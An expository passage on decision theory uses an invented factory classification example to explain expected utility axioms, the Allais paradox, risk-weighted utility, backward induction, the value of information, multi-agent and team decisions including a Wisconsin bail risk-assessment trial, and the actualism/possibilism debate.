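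Independence allows the substitution. If the factory is indifferent between the claim lottery and a certain −385, it must also be indifferent between a 0.875 chance of the claim lottery and a 0.875 chance of −385, given that it gets 15 otherwise. The argument is that the factory can't get the 15 if the device breaks, and the customer has nothing to claim for if it doesn't, so what happens in one case seems not to affect how good the other is.

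The theorem also assumes the reduction of compound lotteries, which means that a person cares only about the overall probabilities of the final prizes, however many stages produce them. The factory can therefore multiply 0.875 by 0.8 and treat the result like any other 0.7 chance of −460. Someone who dislikes waiting through two rounds of uncertainty, or who enjoys the suspense, violates this assumption.

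Psychologists and economists treat multiplying out and substitution as two ways people might evaluate such lotteries. *Using eye tracking to examine strategies for evaluating compound lotteries* describes how a person can either reduce the lottery to its final outcomes or replace each last-stage lottery with its certainty equivalent and then evaluate what remains. Segal (1990), in *Two-Stage Lotteries without the Reduction Axiom*, cites evidence that people don't always obey reduction but do seem to obey compound independence, the axiom behind the method of certainty equivalents. He also notes that the two axioms, together with continuity, imply expected utility, while either axiom alone is compatible with any ranking of one-stage lotteries.

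Continuity is controversial when an outcome is terrible, because it implies that a person will accept a small enough chance of death for a modest gain. This matters for the medical version of the factory's matrix, where the lowest utility stands for immediate death. Many people say they would refuse any risk of death for $10. According to the encyclopedia, however, the same people would presumably cross a street to pick up a $10 bill, which carries a very small chance of being killed.

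### The Allais objection

Independence has attracted more criticism. In 1953 the French economist Maurice Allais described choices that break it and that many people make without seeming irrational. In the encyclopedia's version, someone draws one of 100 numbered tickets, and the lotteries pay as follows:

| Lottery | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–34 | Tickets 35–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | $0 | $2,500 | $2,400 |
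| L2 | $2,400 | $2,400 | $2,400 |
| L3 | $0 | $2,500 | $0 |
| L4 | $2,400 | $2,400 | $0 |

Many people prefer L2 to L1, because L2 pays $2,400 for certain and an extra $100 isn't worth the risk of getting nothing. They also prefer L3 to L4, because they may well get nothing anyway and the extra risk is slight. No utility function fits both preferences. Preferring L2 to L1 requires

0.34 u($2,400) > 0.33 u($2,500) + 0.01 u($0)

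and preferring L3 to L4 requires the opposite inequality.

These preferences also make it impossible to replace a branch with a number, because the value of a branch depends on what the other branches contain. When the ticket is between 1 and 34, L1 and L3 give a gamble with 33 chances in 34 of $2,500, and L2 and L4 give $2,400 for certain. People with Allais's preferences prefer the certain $2,400 when the other tickets pay $2,400, but prefer the gamble when the other tickets pay nothing. For a factory manager with such preferences, the value of a broken device would depend on how well things would have gone if it had not broken.

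A curved utility function cannot capture this attitude. The encyclopedia's article on rivals to expected utility illustrates the difference with two coffee drinkers, who both prefer one cup to a coin toss between two cups and none. One cannot tolerate a second cup. The other would enjoy it as much as the first but doesn't want to risk a guaranteed cup. Expected utility theory has to describe both as getting less from the second cup than from the first. Curvature also gives strange results when used to explain caution about small sums. Matthew Rabin proved in 2000 that an expected utility maximizer who would reject an even chance of losing $100 or winning $110 at every level of wealth must also reject an even chance of losing $1,000 or winning any amount.

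Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Risk and Rationality*, a review of a book by the philosopher Lara Buchak, describes the possible responses to Allais. One can call the preferences irrational, redescribe the choices so that the conflict disappears, or reject expected utility theory. Buchak rejects the theory and proposes risk-weighted expected utility instead. With outcomes x_1 to x_n in order from worst to best, the value of a gamble is

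u(x_1) + Σ_(i≥2) r(P_i) [u(x_i) − u(x_(i−1))]

where P_i is the probability of getting x_i or better. The function r rises from 0 to 1 and expresses how much weight the person gives to improvements that happen only with some probability. If r(p) = p, the formula gives ordinary expected utility. Easwaran (2026), in *Generalizations of risk-weighted expected utility*, summarizes Buchak's reasoning: a better possible outcome must always count in a gamble's favor, but not necessarily in proportion to its probability.

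Take r(p) = p², which makes a person cautious, and let utility equal money again. The value of U_01 becomes

−460 + 0.3² × 375 + 0.125² × 100 ≈ −425

In effect, the claim now has a weight of 0.91 instead of its probability of 0.7. But if the manager works backwards, a broken device is worth −460 + 0.2² × 375 = −445, and the whole gamble is worth −445 + 0.125² × 460, or about −438. The two methods no longer agree, so a risk-weighted manager has to give up either the reduction of compound lotteries or the replacement of branches with numbers.

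One of the two main replies from defenders of expected utility is to describe the outcomes more fully. Getting nothing after turning down a certain $2,400 may bring regret, and "$0 and regret" is a worse outcome than "$0". The Allais preferences then no longer conflict with expected utility. But almost any pattern of choices can be made consistent in this way, so the axioms might rule out nothing.

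The other reply is about choices made over time. Suppose someone with Allais's preferences learns that the ticket is between 1 and 34 and may now choose again. In both pairs, the remaining choice is between $2,400 for certain and 33 chances in 34 of $2,500. If the person chooses the same way both times, they abandon one of their original plans. If they choose differently, their choice depends on what tickets 35 to 100 would have paid, although those tickets can no longer be drawn. The economist Peter Hammond used this kind of reasoning to prove that preferences that avoid regrettable consequences in decision trees must be complete, transitive and satisfy independence. Critics can answer that it is legitimate to care about what might have been, or that a person can stick to a plan.

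The argument about time is weaker when only chance events follow the classification, since nobody has a chance to abandon a plan. A risk-weighted manager can multiply out all the end results and weight them once, but cannot calculate −425 in advance and keep it in a utility matrix. For the component with p_1 = 0.10 in class 0, weighting all the end results together gives about −52, while putting −425 into the matrix and weighting again gives about −69. The matrix entries would depend on the class probabilities.

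The choice between ordinary and risk-weighted expected utility makes little practical difference for a production line if the manager cares about the total over thousands of independent components. That total is almost certain to be close to its average, so both theories give it almost the same value. A patient with one of the two tumor types has only one outcome, with no other cases to average over, so the choice of theory can change which diagnosis the doctor should act on.

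## How do later decisions enter the calculation?

The figure of −335 is based on the assumption that the factory answers every claim in the same way. If the factory can choose a remedy, it will pick the better one when a claim arrives, so the calculation should use that remedy's utility. The calculation still averages over chance events, but it takes the maximum over the available options at each decision.

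### Refund or repair

Suppose, again with invented figures, that a refund costs 475 and that the factory's service desk may repair the device instead. A repair costs 300 if the damage is easy to repair, which has probability 0.7, and 800 if it is hard. If the desk must choose without knowing which it is, it compares 475 with an average repair cost of 0.7 × 300 + 0.3 × 800 = 450, and repairs every device. Since 70% of short-durability components in the wrong device lead to a claim, saving 25 per claim raises U_01 from −335 to −317.5.

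Now suppose that a technician inspects each device first and can always tell how hard the repair will be. With two possible reports and two remedies, the desk has four policies:

| Policy | Average cost of a claim | U_01 |
|---|---|---|
| Always refund | 475 | −335 |
| Always repair | 450 | −317.5 |
| Repair if easy, refund if hard | 0.7 × 300 + 0.3 × 475 = 352.5 | −249.25 |
| Refund if easy, repair if hard | 0.7 × 475 + 0.3 × 800 = 572.5 | −403.25 |

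Without an inspection, the desk has only the first two. The inspection adds the other two, one of which is much better than either.

The service desk's later decision, which it makes only if the device breaks, changes which class the factory should assign to some components now. With U_01 = −249.25, the class threshold rises from 0.091 to 50/(215 + 249.25), or about 0.108. For the component with p_1 = 0.10, class 0 now has an expected utility of 15 × 0.90 − 249.25 × 0.10 ≈ −11.4, while class 1 still has −15. The factory should therefore assign the component to class 0 instead of class 1, although its measurements are the same. The blind choice between refund and repair would not have changed this component's class, because it raises the threshold only to 0.094.

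The calculation leaves the other three entries of the matrix unchanged, which may be wrong. Long-durability components also do some damage in the wrong device, so inspections might save money there too. If they raised U_10 from −35 to −31, class 1 would again be the better choice, though only slightly. An inspection saves 97.5 per claim compared with always repairing, so the desk should order one whenever it costs less than that. But if it costs more than about 51, U_01 drops below −285 and class 1 is again the better choice.

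### The general formula

As before, W_k is the group of chance nodes observed between decisions d_(k−1) and d_k. With n decisions, let W_(n+1) be the nodes that remain unobserved when the last one is made. The expected utility of the best strategy is

Σ_(W_1) max_(d_1) Σ_(W_2) max_(d_2) … Σ_(W_n) max_(d_n) Σ_(W_(n+1)) P(W_1, …, W_(n+1) | d_1, …, d_n) U

Here P is the product of the chance nodes' probabilities and U is the total utility. For the factory, W_1 contains the item's features, d_1 is the assigned class, W_2 contains the claim and the inspection, and d_2 is the remedy. W_3 contains the true class, the breakage and the repair difficulty.

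Backward induction evaluates this formula from the inside out. Let h_k stand for everything the decision maker knows at decision d_k, including earlier decisions. The best expected utility from that point on is

V_k(h_k) = max_(d_k) Σ_(W_(k+1)) P(W_(k+1) | h_k, d_k) V_(k+1)(h_(k+1))

with V_(n+1) = U. One starts with the last decision, where only unobserved events remain, and works back to the first. To find the expected final utility of one particular classification, one stops just before the first maximization.

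Jensen, Jensen and Dittmer (2013), in *From Influence Diagrams to Junction Trees*, derive the long formula from this recursion, assuming only that no decision can affect anything already observed. The probability of an earlier observation then doesn't depend on later choices, so it can move inside the later maximum without changing which alternative is best.

For U_01, the last decision is the remedy. After a report of easy damage, the desk chooses between 15 − 300 = −285 and 15 − 475 = −460, and repairs. After a report of hard damage, it chooses between 15 − 800 = −785 and −460, and refunds. The rest is averaging:

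- claim: 0.7 × (−285) + 0.3 × (−460) = −337.5
- breakage: 0.8 × (−337.5) + 0.2 × (−85) = −287
- device sold: 0.875 × (−287) + 0.125 × 15 = −249.25

(Calculating U_01 by itself treats the true class as given, although the desk never observes it. That is harmless here because only short-durability components break this device, so a claim already reveals the class.)

Raiffa called the method "averaging out and folding back", and maximizing at a decision node is the "folding back" step. Recording the best alternative in each state of information gives the optimal policy. In Shenoy's medical example, for a patient with the symptom, the expected utility is 5.76 with treatment and 5.60 without. For a patient without the symptom, it is 4.42 with treatment and 8.98 without. The physician should therefore treat patients who show the symptom and no others. Averaged over patients with and without the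 symptom, this policy has an expected utility of 0.3075 × 5.76 + 0.6925 × 8.98, or about 7.99.

### Why the order matters

Two neighboring averages, or two neighboring maximizations, can be swapped without changing the result, but swapping an average with a maximization usually changes it because the order represents what the decision maker knows. If the desk's maximization comes inside the average over repair costs, the desk chooses a remedy for each cost separately, which it can do only if it knows the cost. If there is no inspection, an analyst who uses this order by mistake gets −249.25 instead of −317.5 and puts the component with p_1 = 0.10 in the wrong class.

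What is known at each decision restricts the order in which nodes can be removed from an influence diagram. A chance node whose value is unknown when a decision is made must be removed before that decision node, and one whose value is known must be removed after it. *Belief Propagation for Structured Decision Making* (2012) calls the resulting calculation a sum-max-sum rule and notes that it works only in an order consistent with time.

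The mistake in the example made the factory look better off than it was, and a swap in that direction can never do the opposite. Let f(d, w) be the probability of an observation w multiplied by the expected utility of alternative d given w. Then

Σ_w max_d f(d, w) ≥ max_d Σ_w f(d, w)

To prove this, let d* be the alternative that achieves the maximum on the right. For every w, the best alternative is at least as good as d*, so max_d f(d, w) ≥ f(d*, w). Summing over all w gives the result. The two sides are equal only if the same alternative is best, or tied for best, after every observation that can occur.

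The left side is the average of the maxima, for someone who observes w and then chooses, while the right side is the maximum of the averages, for someone who chooses first. Ahmed and Salow, in *Don't Look Now*, compare the two with tax policy. A government that wants the highest total income does at least as well by picking the best tax regime for each state as by applying a single regime to the whole country. In Shenoy's example, a physician who could not see the symptom would do best to treat nobody, with an expected utility of 7.94, so observing it adds only about 0.05.

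A second proof shows more clearly when an observation is worth something. Let q be the probability that a repair is hard. A refund costs 475 and a repair costs 300 + 500q on average, so the desk should refund when q is above 0.35. Plotted against q, the utility of the better remedy is the higher of two straight lines, so it is convex, meaning it never bends downward. A report moves q up or down, but the average of the possible new values is still 0.3. By Jensen's inequality, the average of a convex function over those values is at least its value at 0.3.

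The gain is zero if every possible report leaves q on the same side of 0.35. Suppose the technician is right only 55% of the time, whether the damage is easy or hard. After a report of hard damage, q is

0.3 × 0.55 / (0.3 × 0.55 + 0.7 × 0.45) ≈ 0.34

The report adds no value because the desk should still repair the device. A technician who is right 90% of the time lowers the average cost of a claim to 374.5. The component with p_1 = 0.10 belongs in class 0 only if the technician is right at least 77% of the time.

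*DECIDE-Lab* (Allenbrand, 2026) applies the same proof to laboratory tests. A very accurate test may add little if the patient is so unlikely to have the disease that no result would lead to treatment, while a less accurate test can be valuable for a patient near the treatment threshold. In the paper's example, repeated troponin tests for suspected heart attacks are most valuable for patients at intermediate risk.

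### Good's theorem

In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good used this inequality to prove that free information never lowers the expected utility of a decision. According to *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell, 2024), Good was answering the philosopher A. J. Ayer, who had asked ten years earlier why we should prefer a probability based on more evidence to one based on less, if both are correct relative to their evidence. For example, someone betting on a horse could use the probability that it wins given its jockey, or the probability given its jockey and much else.

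Let s be a state of the world, a an act with utility u(a, s), and e a possible result of an observation. A person who acts without observing gets

max_a Σ_s P(s) u(a, s) = max_a Σ_e Σ_s P(s) P(e | s) u(a, s)

because the probabilities P(e | s) add up to 1 for each state. A person who observes first and then chooses can expect

Σ_e P(e) max_a Σ_s P(s | e) u(a, s) = Σ_e max_a Σ_s P(s) P(e | s) u(a, s)

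because P(e) P(s | e) and P(s) P(e | s) are both the probability of s and e together. The second quantity is an average of maxima and the first is the corresponding maximum of averages, so the second is at least as large.

Shachter describes the same result in terms of the diagram. Adding an informational arc cannot lower the decision maker's expected utility, because someone who hears a weather forecast can still choose the vacation activity they would have chosen without it. However, a wrong forecast may make a particular vacation worse.

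Others found this result before Good. Frank Ramsey proved a version in a note that was not published until long after his death in 1930, and Leonard Savage included one in a 1954 book. Torsell adds Janina Hosiasson, a Polish logician who published two closely related arguments about repeated bets in 1931. Graves (2022), in *The Total Evidence Theorem for Probability Kinematics* (first published in 1989), later proved the theorem for people who revise their probabilities on uncertain evidence, such as a glimpse of a color in poor light.

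### When free information can do harm

One of the theorem's several conditions is that the information is free in a strong sense, meaning that getting it changes neither the available acts nor the utility of any outcome. Schwarz, in *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, gives the example of someone choosing between a crime novel and a biography. They could read a summary of the novel's plot for free, but it would spoil the suspense, so they may sensibly refuse it. An inspection that damages the factory's device is not free in this sense either.

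The observation and the act must also not change the probabilities of the relevant states. This condition often fails when other people respond to what someone knows. *Learning the Value of Value Learning* (2025) points out that more information can lower expected utility in games for this reason. For example, buyers may become suspicious of a used car's low price if they know the seller has inspected the car.

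Good's proof also assumes that the person is certain to respond correctly to whatever they learn. Neth, in *Rational Aversion to Information*, argues that nobody should be certain of this, and describes a coin of unknown bias. If the first toss lands heads, the probability of heads on the second is 2/3, and likewise for tails. Ann may watch the first toss before choosing a bet on the second. An even bet of $1 on the side that came up is then worth $1/3 on average, while a bet that wins $2 or loses $10 is worth −$2. Suppose that Ann might overreact to the first toss and take the larger bet, with probability ε. Watching is then worth

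(1/3)(1 − ε) − 2ε

which is negative if ε is more than 1/7. Ann would do better not to watch and not to bet. Neth thinks that this explains why some people refuse medical tests or avoid checking their investments every day. Good himself noted in 1974 that the theorem does not cover information given to someone else, which matters if the service desk has aims of its own.

Ahmed and Salow question the assumption that the possible observations are mutually exclusive. They imagine a clock with 60 unmarked positions and one hand. A glance tells the observer only that the hand is at its true position or one of the two next to it. If the hand is at 53, the observer learns that it is at 52, 53 or 54, and gives an even number a probability of 2/3. If the hand is at an even number, the observer gives an odd number a probability of 2/3. Someone who can pay 60 cents for a bet that wins $1 on odd, or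 for one that wins $1 on even, will therefore always buy the losing bet after looking. The obvious objection is that an observer who knew exactly which three positions remained could work out the middle one. Ahmed and Salow reply that people may not know exactly what their evidence is. Their reply is debatable for clocks, and the problem it raises is minor for a technician who ticks either "easy" or "hard" on a form.

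The theorem can also fail for people who do not maximize expected utility. Learning that the ticket is between 1 and 34 can lead someone with Allais's preferences to abandon one of their original plans, so they have a reason to avoid finding out in at least one of the two pairs of lotteries. A similar problem arises for people with imprecise probabilities, who have a range of probabilities instead of a single one. *Can free evidence be bad?*, by Seamus Bradley and Katie Steele, shows that Good's theorem does not hold under the plausible decision rules for such people. *Value of Information under Imprecise Probabilities* (2026) finds that, under a rule based on the lowest expected value in the range, free information can have negative value if the person has to act on it, but not if they can commit to a policy that ignores it.

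Some decision theorists treat these failures as an argument for expected utility, because a sensible theory should never require anyone to pay to stay ignorant. Neth answers that expected utility itself recommends ignorance to Ann. Ahmed and Salow add that evidence can move a person's beliefs away from the truth, so a cautious person might reasonably see learning as a risk. They defend a weaker principle, that people should make their acts depend on the true answer to a question whenever they can do so for free. Following this principle doesn't require anyone to learn the answer. For example, the factory could program its service software to order a repair or a refund according to a sensor reading that no employee ever sees. The available rules include "always repair" and "always refund", so the best rule is at least as good as the best choice made without the reading.

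## What if the later decisions are made by someone else, or made badly?

Backward induction gives the right value for a classification only if the people who decide later want the same thing as the person who classifies, remember everything relevant and choose well. Suppose the factory's manager sets U_01 at −249.25, expecting the service desk to repair the easy cases and refund the hard ones. But the desk refunds every claim because a refund is less work, so U_01 is actually −335. For the component with p_1 = 0.10, the manager calculates an expected utility of −11.4 for class 0 and −15 for class 1, and so chooses class 0. The actual expected utility of that choice is −20.

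This mistake costs 5 on each such component, and it leads to the wrong class whenever p_1 is between 0.091 and 0.108. A manager who trusts the desk too little, expecting refunds when it would choose well, will put the same component in class 1 and lose about 3.6.

How to treat a later decision depends on who makes it:

| Who decides later | Treatment in the diagram |
|---|---|
| The same person, or someone with the same aims and all the earlier information | A decision node, solved by backward induction |
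| Someone whose behavior the analyst can predict | A chance node with a predicted policy |
| Someone with other aims, who responds to what others do | A decision node with its own value node, solved as a game |
| Someone with the same aims but less information | A decision node with fewer informational arcs, solved jointly with the other decisions |

### Predicting what the other person will do

The simplest alternative to backward induction is to turn the later decision into a chance node. The analyst replaces the maximization with a table that gives the probability of each remedy in each state of information. The rest of the calculation is ordinary averaging.

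Suppose the desk's records show that it repairs a share q of the devices that look easy to repair and refunds all other claims. Each of these repairs saves 475 − 300 = 175. A short-durability component in the wrong device leads to a claim with probability 0.7, and the damage is easy to repair with probability 0.7, so

U_01 = −335 + 0.7 × 0.7 × 175q = −335 + 85.75q

This equals the value for a desk that always refunds when q = 0 and the value from backward induction when q = 1. At p_1 = 0.10, the two classifications tie when U_01 is −285, which happens at q ≈ 0.58. The manager can therefore put this component in class 0 if the desk repairs at least about 58% of the easy cases.

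The new chance node must keep the arrows that the decision node had. A desk that always makes the better choice repairs 70% of the devices in claims. If the analyst enters this 70% without an arrow from the inspection, the diagram represents a desk that picks devices for repair at random. The average cost of a claim becomes 0.7 × 450 + 0.3 × 475 = 457.5 instead of 352.5, and U_01 becomes about −323 instead of −249.25. The component then goes into the wrong class, even though the overall frequency of repairs is correct.

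Records are also a poor guide if the desk's behavior changes when the factory's does. If the manager starts putting more components in class 0, claims will increase, and overworked staff at the desk may stop reading the inspection reports.

### A risk score shown to a judge

A trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, measured how a human decision maker responds to a classification. After an arrest there, a judicial officer decides whether to release the person on a signature bond, which requires no deposit, or to set cash bail. The Public Safety Assessment assigns points for age and nine criminal-history factors to score the risk that the person will miss court, commit a new crime or commit a violent one. A fixed formula combines the scores with local policy and recommends a signature bond or cash bail, but the judicial officer doesn't have to follow the recommendation.

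Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2025), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, analyzed 1,891 first-arrest cases from the trial. Chance determined whether the judge saw the assessment in a given case, but the researchers could compute the recommendation for every case. In the 2024 version of the paper, Ben-Michael and colleagues give the counts behind these figures:

| Recommendation | Cash bail set when the judge did not see it | Cash bail set when the judge saw it |
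|---|---|---|
| Signature bond | 89 of 599 (15%) | 70 of 613 (11%) |
| Cash bail | 149 of 344 (43%) | 173 of 335 (52%) |

The right-hand column gives the kind of predicted policy that a chance node needs. Judges who saw a recommendation of cash bail followed it only about half the time. Seeing the assessment raised judges' overall agreement with it by 5.6 percentage points (standard error 2.0), but they still went against it in about a quarter of cases. An analyst who treated the recommendation as the final decision would be badly wrong about what happens next.

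The researchers also asked whether the assessment made the judge's decisions more accurate. They counted cash bail as a mistake if the person would not have offended on a signature bond, and a signature bond as a mistake if the person did offend. But nobody can observe how someone given cash bail would have behaved on a signature bond.

Because of randomization, the share of people who would not offend on a signature bond should be the same in both groups, apart from chance differences. If judges who see the assessment release more of these people on signature bonds, they must set cash bail for correspondingly fewer of them. So the change in unnecessary cash bail can be calculated from the outcomes of people released on signature bonds, although its level in either group remains unknown.

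Ben-Michael and colleagues found no significant change in the error rate. They also estimated that following the recommendation automatically would have led to more unnecessary cash bail than the judge's own decisions. For new crimes, the judge alone was clearly better if an unnecessary cash bail counts at least 1.78 times as much as a release followed by a new crime. At lower ratios, the researchers could not tell which was better. As with the factory's components, the better decision maker depends on the utilities of the two mistakes.

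These results come from about 40% of the trial's cases. *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Danser, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) summarizes the full trial, which enrolled cases from mid-2017 to the end of 2019. Among people with a score of 5 out of 6 for new crimes, 45% received a signature bond when the assessment was available and 58% when it was not. But 28% of all people in the group with the assessment committed a new crime, compared with 27% in the other group, which was not a significant difference. Missed court dates, violent crimes, days in jail and measures of racial fairness did not change significantly either.

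Danser and colleagues tentatively suggest two explanations. The assessment may have been poor at separating high-risk from low-risk people. Bail may also have had little effect. They estimate that only about 5% of those arrested would offend on a signature bond but not under bail. If that is right, even the 13-point shift at a score of 5 would prevent new offenses in fewer than 1% of those cases. An expected utility therefore depends on how the later decision maker responds and how much that person's choice affects the outcome.

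This was one simple tool in one county, and judges might respond differently to a more accurate one. But the result is not unusual. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre, 2026) reviewed research on risk assessment in criminal justice and concluded that such tools have so far changed judges' bail and sentencing decisions only modestly, if at all.

### When the other person has different aims

The service desk might always refund because repairs come out of its own budget, while the sales department pays for refunds. A repair would then cost the desk 300 or 800 and a refund would cost it nothing, so refunding would be the better choice for the desk. The manager could predict this policy without a table of past behavior by maximizing the desk's utility at the remedy node. Valuing the result with the factory's utility again gives −335.

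Knowing the desk's aims, and not only its record, lets the manager work out what would happen under different rules. For example, if the desk also had to pay for refunds, it would repair the easy cases, and U_01 would rise to −249.25.

Working backwards is enough here because the desk moves last and has the information it needs, but it isn't enough when two people must each choose without seeing the other's choice. Suppose a dishonest customer with a working device can claim a refund of 475. The desk can check whether a device is really broken at a cost of 19, and a customer caught cheating loses 95 in time and shipping. Customers would always gain by cheating if the desk never checked, but if it always checked, nobody would cheat and the checks would waste money.

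In game theory, the solution is an equilibrium, a set of policies in which nobody can do better by changing only their own. At the equilibrium in this example, the desk checks five claims in six at random, and 4% of claims are false. A dishonest customer then expects to gain nothing from cheating, because (1/6) × 475 − (5/6) × 95 = 0. The desk is also indifferent, because a check saves 0.04 × 475 = 19 on average, which is what the check costs.

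Daphne Koller and Brian Milch introduced multi-agent influence diagrams, which give each agent its own decision and value nodes. According to *Influence Diagrams for Team Decision Analysis* (Detwarasiti and Shachter, 2005), these diagrams assume that every player has perfect recall, and Koller and Milch solve them with general methods for games. The extra detail is worthwhile when a change in one person's policy would change another's. For example, last year's 4% rate of false claims would not justify ending the checks, because people would file more false claims without them.

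A game can also have several equilibria. The expected utility of a classification then depends on which equilibrium the analyst expects, so the diagram and its numbers may not determine a single U_ij.

### Teams and people who forget

People can share all their aims and still lack each other's information. Detwarasiti and Shachter define a team as decision makers who agree on the probabilities and utilities but are responsible for different decisions, and they treat the team as a single person with imperfect recall. The calculation is the same whether the service desk never learned how the factory classified a component or the manager learned it and forgot.

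Steffen Lauritzen and Dennis Nilsson's limited memory influence diagrams drop the no-forgetting assumption, so the arrows into a decision show everything the decision maker knows. Their example is a pig breeder who tests each pig for a disease once a month and decides whether to treat it. The breeder keeps no records of individual pigs, and so knows only the latest test result. In the third month, a breeder with full records would need a policy covering 32 combinations of three test results and two earlier treatment decisions, while a breeder without records needs one covering only the two possible results of the latest test.

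Such a diagram may describe a real gap in what people know, or it may be a deliberate simplification. Detwarasiti and Shachter mention organizations in which people make decisions in parallel, cases where keeping full records is impractical, and teams that want to give some members simple rules.

Backward induction can fail in these diagrams. Suppose that the claim form no longer shows which kind of device broke, so the service desk has to use the same remedy for both kinds. For one pattern of measurements, the expected utilities per component are as follows (these figures are invented and unrelated to the earlier ones):

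| Class assigned | Desk refunds | Desk repairs |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −20 | −40 |
| 1 | −30 | −15 |

If the form showed the device, the desk would refund claims for class 0 devices and repair class 1 devices. The factory would compare −20 with −15 and choose class 1. Without this information, the desk has to consider how many of these components go into each device. If a share w goes into class 0, refunds are better when

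−20w − 30(1 − w) > −40w − 15(1 − w)

which means that w must be greater than 3/7. But w is the result of the factory's classification policy, and backward induction is supposed to settle the remedy before it considers the classification. The last decision can't be solved first, because the best remedy depends on a policy that nobody has chosen yet.

Class 1 with repairs yields a utility of −15, but an analyst who guesses that w is one half will miss it. They will conclude that the desk should refund, and then that the factory should choose class 0, for a utility of −20. Reconsidering one decision at a time won't correct this, because class 0 is the factory's best choice when the desk refunds, and refunding is the desk's best choice when the factory uses class 0. To find the better strategy, the analyst has to compare whole strategies.

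Forgetting is harmless when the lost information would not affect the later choice. For example, the original measurements no longer matter once the desk knows which device broke.

Detwarasiti and Shachter analyze a larger example, adapted from Jacob Marschak and Roy Radner's work on teams. A shipyard has a new dock and an old, less efficient one. A dock supervisor first decides whether to move some equipment from the new dock to the old one, which makes the old dock cheaper to use and the new one more expensive. A West manager and an East manager, who each receive a private offer for a ship, either high or low, then decide whether to accept it. Both managers know what the supervisor decided, but neither knows the other's offer.

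If the equipment stays in place, the profits are:

| Ships built | Profit |
|---|---|
| West only | 11 if the West offer is high, 9 if it is low |
| East only | 19 if the East offer is high, 1 if it is low |
| Both, with two high offers | 15 |
| Both, with a low West offer and a high East offer | 13 |

The West offer is high with probability 0.25. The East offer is high with probability 0.9 if the West offer is high, and with probability 0.1 if the West offer is low.

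In the best strategy, the equipment stays where it is, the East manager accepts only a high offer and the West manager accepts only a low one. It seems odd to turn down the better price. But a high offer in the West is a sign that the East manager probably has one too, and an East ship at a high price is worth most when it has the new dock to itself. The expected profit is

0.225 × 19 + 0.075 × 13 + 0.675 × 9 ≈ 11.3

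A West manager who thought only about the West ship would never find this policy. In another strategy, the supervisor moves the equipment, the West manager accepts every offer and the East manager accepts only high ones. This strategy yields 10.8, and none of the three can improve it alone. Detwarasiti and Shachter tried improving one person's policy at a time, in six orders, and in four of them the method stopped at this strategy.

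The desk in the game with dishonest customers has to be unpredictable, but a team never needs to randomize. A random strategy's expected utility is an average of the expected utilities of definite strategies, so at least one definite strategy must be as good as the random one.

### Will do or could do?

So far the later decision maker has been someone else. Now suppose the manager also runs the service desk. They could repair the easy cases but know from experience that they will refund everything. Should the manager classify the component based on what they could do later or what they will do?

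Philosophers have debated this question since the 1970s. Holly Smith (then Holly Goldman) introduced their standard case, Professor Procrastinate, in 1978, and *Oughts, options, and actualism* (Jackson and Pargetter, 1986) made it well known. In the version in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Actualism and Possibilism in Ethics* (2019), a student asks the professor to review a paper before a job talk. If the professor agrees and writes the review, the student will get a first-rate job. If the professor declines, someone else will give mediocre comments and the student will get a second-rate job. If the professor agrees but doesn't write the review, the student will get no job. If the professor agreed, they could write the review but wouldn't.

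Possibilists say the professor ought to agree, because the best course of action open to the professor includes agreeing. Actualists say the professor ought to decline, because declining would actually lead to a better outcome than agreeing.

PhilPapers' *actualism and possibilism in ethics* lists three features of the disputed cases. The person can do something well, do it badly or not do it at all. Doing it well is best and doing it badly is worst. And if the person did it, they would do it badly. The component with p_1 = 0.10 fits this description. Class 0 followed by sensible repairs yields −11.4, class 1 yields −15, and class 0 followed by automatic refunds yields −20. A possibilist manager chooses class 0 and an actualist chooses class 1.

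Actualists argue from the results. Someone who cared about the student and knew the professor well would hope that the professor declined. A student without a job would get little comfort from knowing that the professor could have written an excellent review. Possibilists answer that this makes it too easy to escape an obligation. Only unwillingness stops the professor from writing the review, and it seems wrong that being unreliable should reduce someone's obligations. An actualist can reply that the professor may deserve blame for being unreliable, but that this is no reason to let the student suffer.

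Possibilists also have a logical objection: if someone ought to do two things together, it seems that they ought to do each of them. The best thing the professor can do is agree to write the review and then write it, so it seems that the professor ought to do both. But actualism says that the professor ought not to agree. Jackson and Pargetter accept that no ethical theory should make it impossible to do everything one ought. An actualist can reply that it is possible here, because if the professor were going to write the review after agreeing, declining would no longer be right and the conflict would disappear. Possibilists will find it strange that people can change what they ought to do now simply by being more willing to do something later.

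Some philosophers take positions in between. Cohen and Timmerman, in *Actualism, Possibilism, and the Nature of Consequentialism*, also discuss securitism, on which what a person ought to do depends on what they can make sure of by forming the right intentions now. The professor ought to agree if a firm decision today would get the review written, and decline if they would fail to write it whatever they decided today. Timmerman and Cohen have defended a hybrid view with two senses of "ought". The moral "ought" requires a person to follow the best course they can, while the practical "ought" takes their failings into account and may require them to do something wrong now to avoid doing something worse later.

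The actualist's question is the right one for calculating an expected utility, because an expected utility is an average over what will follow, and −11.4 is the value of a course of events that isn't going to happen. If the manager's future behavior is uncertain, the earlier formula applies, and class 0 is the better choice after all if the manager expects to repair at least 58% of the easy cases. But possibilists have a point that matters in practice. If the manager could change the desk's habits with one instruction, the diagram should give that instruction its own decision node rather than treat the habits as outside the manager's control.

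### Sophisticated and resolute choice

Decision theorists have a related debate about people whose preferences change as events unfold. Unlike Professor Procrastinate, who fails to do what he ought to do, these people may be doing exactly what they prefer at each moment.

Someone with Allais's preferences, for example, may prefer the gamble on $2,500 when tickets 35 to 100 pay nothing, but switch to the certain $2,400 after learning that the ticket is between 1 and 34. What should they plan to do?

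A naive chooser plans to gamble and then changes their mind. A sophisticated chooser foresees this, rules out any plan they won't carry out, and picks the best of the rest. Peter Hammond contrasted these two approaches in the 1970s. In this example, the sophisticated chooser accepts that they will end up with the $2,400 option. They would even pay a small amount in advance to remove the later choice, because they currently prefer the gamble. Sophisticated choice is a form of backward induction that uses the preferences the person will have at each decision.

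In *Rationality and Dynamic Choice* (1990), the philosopher Edward McClennen defended a third approach, resolute choice. A resolute chooser adopts the best plan and carries it out, even though a person starting afresh at the later stage would choose something else. In the example, they gamble as planned. McClennen argues mainly that resolute people do better by their own standards, because they get the plan they wanted without paying anyone to bind them to it.

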